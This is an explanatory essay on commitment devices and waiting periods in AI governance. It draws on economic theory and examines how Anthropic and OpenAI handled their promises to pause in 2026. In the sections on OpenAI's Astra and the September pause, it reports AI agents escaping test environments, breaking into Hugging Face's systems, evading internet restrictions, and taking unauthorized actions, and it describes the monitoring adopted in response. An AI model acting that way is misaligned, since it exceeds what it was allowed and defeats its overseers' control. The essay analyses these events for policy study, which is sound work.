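# Commitment devices and mandatory waiting periods in AI governance

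## What is a commitment device, and why would an AI developer or a government want one?

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that makes a later choice impossible or less attractive. Savers use one when they lock money away until Christmas, and legislatures use one when they write a debt limit into a constitution. In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, the idea appears in developers' promises to pause when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, mandatory delays before anyone may use or release a new model, and rules that force companies to disclose what they have built.

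Commitment devices reduce discretion, the freedom of a person or body to decide a case on its merits when it arises, but they seldom eliminate it. Someone still has to decide whether the rule's condition is met, and someone can usually suspend or rewrite the rule. A device's effect therefore depends on which decisions it removes and which it only transfers to someone else.

### How a new model comes into use

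Most of the proposals concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A developer begins with pretraining, in which thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from text and other data. Further training then turns the model into an assistant or agent that follows instructions. The developer can estimate how much computation this will take before it starts, but it cannot know precisely what the finished model will be able to do.

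A developer's staff, sometimes with outside assessors, test whether a model could break into computer networks, carry out AI research by itself or help someone make a biological weapon. Several developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, for instance to write the company's own code. A developer can withdraw a model that it offers through its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published, because anyone may have kept a copy. Outsiders notice a release at once but may learn nothing about internal deployment, so it is much easier to write a rule about release than about internal deployment.

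### Ulysses, and the buyer of a house

The standard example of self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. The social theorist Jon Elster built a theory of precommitment on the story in the 1970s. Drawing on Elster, the philosopher Bruno Verbeek defines commitment as acting at one time to remove some of one's later options without adding new ones. Strictly, this excludes fines and loss of reputation, which penalize an option but leave it open. A broader definition that includes such penalties is more useful here, because a company or a government can set up a penalty far more easily than it can remove an option.

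Ulysses binds himself because he expects the song to change what he wants. The economist Thomas Schelling described a motive that applies even when a person's wants stay the same. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that in bargaining "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Say a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Merely insisting on $16,000 will not convince a seller who knows what the house is worth to him. But the buyer can gain by, in effect, giving up the option of paying more. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $20,000 would then cost him $25,000. The seller can see this, so the seller's best course is to accept the lower price.

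Schelling also noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Contractual commitments like this often just shift the bargaining to other people, in the hope that they will be harder to reach or less willing to give way. Any AI rule is open to the same doubt if its enforcer can be persuaded not to enforce it.

He also explained why an organisation might welcome a constraint that looks like only a burden. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. Nobody wants a lawsuit, but a company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other side couldn't hold it to its promises.

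### Time inconsistency

Even a promise made by someone who is sincere and knows their own mind can need support, because the plan that is best to announce today may not be the one they want to carry out tomorrow. This problem is called time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the classic paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), illustrates it with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams or levees. People would stay away if they believed this, but they know that once the houses are built, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build, and the government pays for the levees.

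The government acts sensibly at each step, since levees are the best choice once the houses exist. But the builders came because they expected levees, and by the time the government decides whether to build them, it is too late to influence that choice. In the mathematics, a single term represents the effect of future policy on current private decisions. Step-by-step planning omits this term, which the optimal plan includes.

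*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the pair's Nobel Prize, points out that the result can hold even when the government and its citizens want the same things and no unforeseen shock occurs. The theory became famous for its application to inflation. In the model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expect, so a government that decides afresh each year is always tempted to push inflation slightly above expectations. People come to expect this, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment than if the government had been unable to try. The paper traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to Kydland and Prescott's work.

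A developer's promise to stop has the same structure. Suppose a company announces that it will halt development if tests show that its newest model could do most of the work of building a successor. The announcement immediately attracts cautious researchers, reassures customers, and leads legislators to see less need to step in. Two years later, a model meets that condition while a rival is a few months behind. The researchers have already joined, and the legislators have turned to other issues. If the company stops, it will lose its lead, and its managers can say, perhaps truthfully, that someone less careful will take it. Rewriting the promise is now more attractive than keeping it, even though the company's values haven't changed.

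A company that expects to make more promises has a reputation to protect. Schelling thought that many agreements hold because cheating would destroy future dealings worth more than the immediate gain. But a danger line may be the one case where the immediate gain looks larger than the value of all later dealings. Anyone who foresees this will discount the promise from the start, so even a sincere developer gets little credit for it. This is the best reason for a developer to want a commitment device with some means of enforcement.

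Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules, and said the case for rules does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". They wanted simple rules so that everyone could see when one was broken. They also suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only after a two-year delay, with some allowance for emergencies. This delay is a waiting period, a fixed minimum time between one step and the next. It constrains a government because a change that takes effect in two years cannot be used to exploit the situation the government faces today.

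### Two companies at the danger line

Suppose two rival companies, A and B, have both promised to stop at the danger line, and both reach it. In each pair of numbers below, the first is A's gain and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by continuing whether B stops (4 against 3) or continues (1 against 0), and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. Schelling used a game like this to show when bargainers need enforceable promises. If the two must choose at the same time, both need to be bound. If one can visibly stop first, only the other needs to have bound itself to follow.

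If both companies face a penalty above 1 for breaking the promise, each does better by stopping, whatever the other does. With a penalty of one half, both still continue, and each ends with one half instead of the 1 it would have had with no device. A does even worse if it alone faces a strong penalty, because it stops and gets 0 while B continues and gets 4. This explains the interest in pledges that bind a developer only if its rivals accept the same terms.

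Much depends on the figure of 4, which assumes that a company that continues alone comes out ahead, even allowing for the danger. If the managers believed the danger was grave enough to lower that figure to 2, neither would want to continue while the other stopped, and each would continue only out of fear that the other was about to. Penalties would then matter less than a reliable way for each to see what the other is doing. People who disagree about which AI rules are worth having often disagree about how well a company would fare by continuing alone.

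The table also leaves out everyone who works for neither company. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on them, which gives a government reason to bind developers even if both would rather race. This may not count as self-binding, and Elster came to doubt that the term suits politics. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) recalled the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's objection that political actors want to tie other people's hands and never their own. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and noted that Ulysses constrained others too, by putting wax in the rowers' ears. A leading developer that supports a compulsory delay for the whole industry may be tying its own hands, or mainly those of competitors it would like to hold back.

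Governments also have reason to bind themselves. The chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* opens with the old argument that a political community adopts a constitution to guard against its own predictable unwise decisions. It cites Spinoza on the Persian kings, who could not repeal laws once they were established. A government that announces it will block dangerous models is in the same position as the government in the flood plain example. By the time a model is ready, companies have already invested, the jobs exist, and a foreign competitor may be close.

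### When people choose their own device

Two field experiments on savings in the Philippines show what happens when people can design and accept such constraints for themselves. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank on the island of Mindanao to offer an account from which clients could withdraw nothing until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was the only reason to choose it. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28 percent) accepted.

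After twelve months, average balances in the group assigned to receive the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, equal to roughly 81 percent of what clients had held before. That estimate is weak, since it is significant only at the 10 percent level and the average gain over another group, which the bank visited and only urged to save, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. There is stronger evidence that the offer made clients about 10 percentage points more likely to raise their savings by at least a fifth. Half of those who opened an account made no deposits after the first.

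In *When Commitment Fails* (2018), Anett John tested a stricter version with another Mindanao bank. Clients agreed to pay in a fixed sum every week or two. Anyone who fell three installments behind lost the account and paid a charity the penalty they had set when signing. Of the 423 people offered the account, 114 (27 percent) accepted. Average savings rose by 429 pesos more in the group offered the account than in the control group, about three times the effect of an account that only restricted withdrawals.

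The average combines 51 clients who completed their plan with 63, or 55 percent, who defaulted and paid the penalty. Of those 63, 35 stopped right after the opening deposit, whereas bad luck would have spread the defaults across the months. John's preferred explanation is that these clients knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it. Four in five had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed. In John's model, a penalty too small to change behaviour is worse than none, because the client fails to save and also loses the penalty. The penalty of one half in the two-company table has the same result.

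The same mechanism may apply to AI companies, although the 55 percent figure for low-income savers does not predict how often developers will break their word. A company that writes its own safety policy also sets its own stakes, well before it feels the pressure the policy is meant to withstand, and it has every reason to expect that it will keep its word. A company might also knowingly choose a weak pledge because it can earn public credit, a temptation John's clients did not have.

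### The parts of a device

These arrangements have the same parts, however different they look. The table compares John's account with a simple pledge like the one imagined above.

| Part | What it is | John's savings account | A developer's pledge to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or measurement that sets the rule in motion | Client falls three installments behind | Test result above a stated level |
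| Clock | When the rule starts and how long it runs | Savings plan of three to six months | Until the developer considers its safeguards adequate |
| Judge | The party who decides whether the trigger is met | The bank | The developer |
| Cost of breach | What the bound party loses | Penalty of at least 150 pesos | Reputation |
| Override | A power to suspend, shorten or extend the rule in a particular case | Medical emergency, death in the family, relocation, natural disaster | The developer can revise the pledge |

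Schelling advised tying a commitment's trigger to visible acts, even ones that do not matter in themselves, and leaving as little room for judgment as possible. A law may have to punish carrying a weapon, for example, because using it is harder to catch in time. As a counterexample, he cited the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which said in 1950 that it would give larger sums to countries with sound policies and smaller sums to the rest. The agency had never set the base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had raised or lowered a country's aid, and the plan convinced few. An AI rule could use the amount of computation as its trigger, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Test results are a closer measure of danger, though they leave much more to interpretation.

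The judge and the override raise a problem that the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc puts to his students. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie the ropes or the one begging them to undo the knots. An executive who asks to lift a pause may have learned something new about the model's safety, or may only have heard how close the rival is, and an outsider can't easily tell which. The savings accounts dealt with this by naming the permitted exits in advance, and Ashraf and colleagues required paperwork for each, such as a hospital bill or a death certificate. No client in either experiment used the exits in the first six months, so a narrow override need not defeat the commitment, at least when an outsider controls the override. It is harder to decide how much flexibility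 to leave when nobody can list the emergencies beforehand.

Commitment devices also differ in what keeps them in force. A promise depends on reputation, which, as Schelling noted, works only if the public can see both the promise and whether it was kept. Whoever made the promise can usually amend it alone. With a law, a legislature holds that power instead of the company, and regulators and courts judge breaches. All three have discretion and face pressures of their own.

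A technical lock removes the option itself. Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault and trucks with signs announcing that the driver does not control the alarm. A robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot open the vault or turn off the alarm. The AI counterpart would be something like a chip that stops working without a fresh authorisation code. But someone still holds the key, and a lock is of little use on a weak container. Most of the clients in the first savings experiment also bought a locked money box to which only the bank had a key. Ashraf and colleagues considered it a weak physical barrier at best, because anyone who wanted the money could break it open.

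## Have AI companies kept their promises to pause?

Two AI developers have promised to stop work under conditions that outsiders can check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but dropped that promise in February 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a rule to halt development of any model that reached its highest danger level. In August 2026 it concluded that a model called Astra might have reached that level. It stopped part of the work on Astra, continued the rest, and had launched the model by 11 September.

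Neither company openly broke its word. Anthropic changed its promise, and OpenAI decided for itself what its promise required.

### If-then commitments

Both promises are if-then commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. The trigger is usually a test result, and the required response is mostly work, such as building better filters on what the model will answer or tightening security around its weights. The company has to pause only if that work is late, so a company that prepares early enough never has to stop. People can accept the same rule whether they expect the dangerous ability next year or in twenty years.

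The "then" in an if-then commitment is hard to write because it covers models that do not exist yet. Anthropic (2026), in the post announcing the third version of its policy, explained that it had sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, and deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more.

According to the same post, Anthropic had hoped that its staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, that rival companies would adopt similar policies, and that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act too. Anthropic says the first two hopes largely came true. It built filters against chemical and biological misuse to meet ASL-3, and within months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. The effort to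 persuade governments and other developers mostly failed, and that failure did much to undo the promise to pause.

### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's system of safety levels, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaces the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

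The second version, in October 2024, still included the promise to pause but changed how Anthropic would decide whether it applied. Instead of fixing its tests in advance, the company required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also doubled the longest interval between full assessments, from three months to six. The first version would have automatically required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help, while the second treated that ability as a "checkpoint" that led to more testing. Anthropic said it no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first set, called for ASL-3.

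Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully followed the first version of its policy. Its page of policy updates lists the lapses: one round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that these lapses had posed little risk to safety, and concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make the policy more flexible. The breaches were small and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them, but it responded to the late tests partly by allowing itself more time.

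A more telling change came in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards. It amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just as the standard first applied.

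The ASL-3 episode is the best evidence that Anthropic's promise affected its behavior. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, even though it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold that required them. It later reported that the burden had been reasonable.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to a harder threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model reached it, the policy required Anthropic to set out the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had said it would.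 Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In it, the company blames a collective action problem. It argues that the public is exposed to the combined risk from all developers, whatever any one of them does. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

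This reasoning nearly matches the two-company table, in which the company that stops alone gets 0. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member, defending the more flexible approach, contrasted it with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and confirmed that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models.

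Anthropic's post gives further reasons, including the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. The company had expected this to be obvious to everyone, but found a "zone of ambiguity" instead. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. This uncertainty weakens a company's case for asking rivals and governments to stop.

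Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the safeguards for the higher levels looked unachievable for a company acting alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a research organisation, which described its strictest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet, but it chose not to because that would have defeated the policy's purpose.

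### The case against dropping it

The obvious objection is that a promise to pause has to withstand competition. A developer with no close rival can stop whenever it likes and hardly needs a commitment device. Anthropic acknowledges in its post that when it wrote the first policy, it already saw that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. A promise to pause when safeguards are missing matters most in that situation.

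The timing also fits the problem of time inconsistency. Anthropic benefited from the promise from 2023 on. It counts among its successes that other companies copied the policy and that the policy's principles informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic kept those gains after it dropped the promise. Readers of the 2023 policy could not tell which terms Anthropic would keep as it neared a threshold, and readers of the 2026 policy cannot tell either.

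Anthropic's defenders can reply that it changed course openly, gave its reasons, and did so before reaching the higher levels. That is better than quietly redefining ASL-4 or breaking the promise when it came due. It also matters whether the company is right that a lone pause would make the world less safe. If a pause by a leading developer prompted others to follow or a legislature to act, the old promise would have been worth keeping even if that seriously hurt the company. But if rivals simply took the lead, Anthropic would have lost its influence for little gain.

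The episode is still a fairly clear test of commitment devices. Unlike the savers in the Philippines, who could leave early only for reasons named beforehand, Anthropic could rewrite any part of its policy, which it called a living document. The promise affected how the company prepared for ASL-3, whose requirements it could meet, but Anthropic dropped the promise before keeping it might have become hard.

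### What took its place

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding measures are now recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

Anthropic publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". It also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and the protections in place, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what development or release should follow. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside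 trustees that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report if the argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

Outside experts must review a report when it covers a sufficiently powerful model and the public version omits important information. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may criticise the company's reasoning, but they have no power to delay anything.

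Some promises to delay remain in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that Anthropic has, or will very soon have, such a model and that no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
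| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained | Delay as needed until Anthropic matches or exceeds their protections |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The second row resembles the kind of pledge that makes sense in the two-company game, since it binds Anthropic once the others have shown they are being careful. But neither promise to delay applies when two or three companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic also judges the evidence about its competitors itself, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

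Anthropic then made three smaller revisions by the end of May 2026. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Later that month it gave the Trust power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In May it changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic soon chose to pause some of its AI work. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company did so after security incidents during tests of its models, then resumed most of the work under new safeguards. A company can evidently pause without having promised to. Giving up the promise mainly means that other people can no longer count on a pause, or point to one that should have happened.

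### OpenAI's rule for a "Critical" model

OpenAI adopted its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under the first version, OpenAI had to stop developing any model that still scored "critical", the level above "high", once protective measures were taken into account.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target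 when given only a general goal.

For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes such measures for High models but leaves those for Critical models to be written later. OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level.

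So the length of the halt depends on how quickly OpenAI can write a standard for itself. The framework also requires that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger, but OpenAI judges that too. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the process. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, complains that the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI has to be that they work, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

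Sources also disagree about whether OpenAI still had a team to run the process when it was needed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

### Astra reaches the line

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra "that do not yet meet these strengthened security control requirements". Work that met them could continue. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, for risky actions.

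The company was already dealing with a separate failure in which agents running on other OpenAI models had, in the preceding weeks, escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account of what the company had stopped. Much of it was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's announcements over the next six weeks show how the restrictions changed.

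| Date in 2026 | Stopped or held back | Continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet; two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Some research, once it had moved to more secure systems |
| 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Astra work that did |
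| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run; a significant number of Astra tasks | Smaller training runs and tests; some Astra training |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | General access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | Preparations for Astra's release |
| After 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use involving the most capable models | Work outside those limits |

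On 18 August OpenAI also changed its rules to require stronger isolation for any task that ran model-written code, and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time, automated monitors would check training and tests that involved tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

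OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a rule depends on a developer's assessment of its own models, the developer could make the same mistake when applying it.

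On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model met the Critical threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer outside the browser. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm and that it could release the model.

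The evidence for the safeguards came from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident and run without the usual protections, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the forbidden requests. OpenAI relied on further filters and monitoring to catch such cases, and Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first.

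Astra was publicly available by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for it was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

### Did the rule work?

There is a good case that OpenAI kept its promise. It had described the danger in writing long before it had a model like Astra. When test results came close to that description, the company acted within a day, in public, and before it was sure. It stopped work that lacked proper protection, delayed a commercially valuable model, and accepted higher costs for future training. The framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI merely forecasts will reach Critical, so the company's response on 7 August fits the document as a whole. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026)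 said the framework required the slowdown. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

The framework's instruction was to "halt further development", but OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. It stopped only the tasks that did not meet its new controls, though the instruction makes no exception for tasks that do. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, but it did not. On 1 September it was still linking to the April 2025 version, which contains no detailed standard for Critical safeguards. The company worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed while it was already developing one.

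OpenAI can defend itself by pointing to the wording of its commitment, which requires a halt only for models that have Critical capability. On 7 August, it had concluded only that it could not rule out that capability. By the time it formally classified Astra as Critical, it had described the necessary safeguards and judged them sufficient. OpenAI therefore never publicly held both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were inadequate, so the requirement to halt never took full effect.

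That defence is sound within limits, but it shows that the instruction could do little to constrain an unwilling company. OpenAI chose when to make the formal finding and what would satisfy it, both while preparing a product. According to Fortune, the company regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Outsiders therefore have to take its judgment of Astra largely on trust, though none of this shows that the judgment was wrong.

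It is also hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the rule. OpenAI dated the two-week training pause from the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part, yet Fortune (2026) reported that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A company that had just lost control of its agents would probably have tightened security without any framework. The rule's clearest effect came on 7 August, when it gave OpenAI a reason to disclose a test result and treat uncertainty as grounds for caution. The rule largely settled whether OpenAI would respond, but the company still decided how much to stop and when to restart.

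### The September pause

OpenAI's next pause was broader and unrelated to any capability threshold. On 20 September an AI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during a training exercise. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The company promised to keep the pause in place until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more adversarial testing, according to a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

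The incident mattered because OpenAI had assumed in its safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, that the model could not reach the internet. The failure of a stated assumption is a clearer trigger than a test score because people only have to decide whether something the company relied on has turned out to be false, not whether the model is dangerous in general. But this trigger works only after a protection has failed.

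The experience of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 suggests that companies stop work more readily in response to incidents than to thresholds. Anthropic had no general duty to pause but suspended some activities after its own incidents. OpenAI had such a duty and interpreted it narrowly in August, but it stopped much more work in September after another escape.

These cases also offer some evidence on whether one company's pause leads others to follow. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was slowing Astra, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. By September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing with staff whether rivals might agree to a voluntary pause together. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*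 (A News, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for industry-wide standards. Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for promising less. Still, OpenAI paused despite the disadvantage, which counts against the idea that competition makes it impossible for any company to pause alone.

### If a rival releases first

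The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's framework says that OpenAI may adjust the level of safeguards it requires in an area if a rival releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

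These conditions do constrain OpenAI, and the duty to announce is the most useful because outsiders can easily see whether OpenAI has met it. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a dangerous model is freely available, a second one may add little to the danger. One company's careless release therefore helps justify another. If every careful developer had the same clause, one reckless release would allow all of them to lower their safeguards to just above the reckless company's level.

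The clause does not directly suspend the instruction to halt, but a lower standard for safeguards would also make it easier to resume work, because the halt ends when OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Even if the clause is not invoked, the Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI did not rely on the clause in its announcements about Astra. The clause was still in force on 1 September, when OpenAI cleared Astra for release under the 2025 framework, and OpenAI does not seem to have replaced that version since. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to address new legal requirements, which kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The promised revision could keep, tighten or remove the clause.

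### How other companies' promises compare

Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual in having written commitments specific enough for people to dispute whether they were kept. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other hazardous industries, covering how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

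Stelling and colleagues found that nearly all the companies failed to specify the capability level at which they would pause development. A company with a weak framework may therefore have a cleaner record than one with a strong framework, because it has made fewer promises that it could break. The grades measure what companies wrote, however, and a high score would not have prevented Anthropic from rewriting its policy two months later.

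A second study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, examined whether companies had kept eight commitments they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. These included testing models for dangers and protecting model weights, but none was a promise to pause. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

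A company that scored zero here may have secured its weights well but published nothing about it. Outsiders mostly could not tell, so reputation could do little to enforce this commitment. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they are meeting their public commitments, in a form others can verify.

The president called a newer pledge, the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, "morally binding". If it is only morally binding, a company that breaks it risks just its reputation, as with the 2023 commitments.

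## What would a waiting period before new models may do AI research achieve?

A promise to pause at a danger threshold works only if someone decides that a model is dangerous, and Anthropic and OpenAI both found that hard to decide. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule that does not depend on that judgment: it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. On the same day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring every frontier developer in the United States to wait 60 to 90 days.

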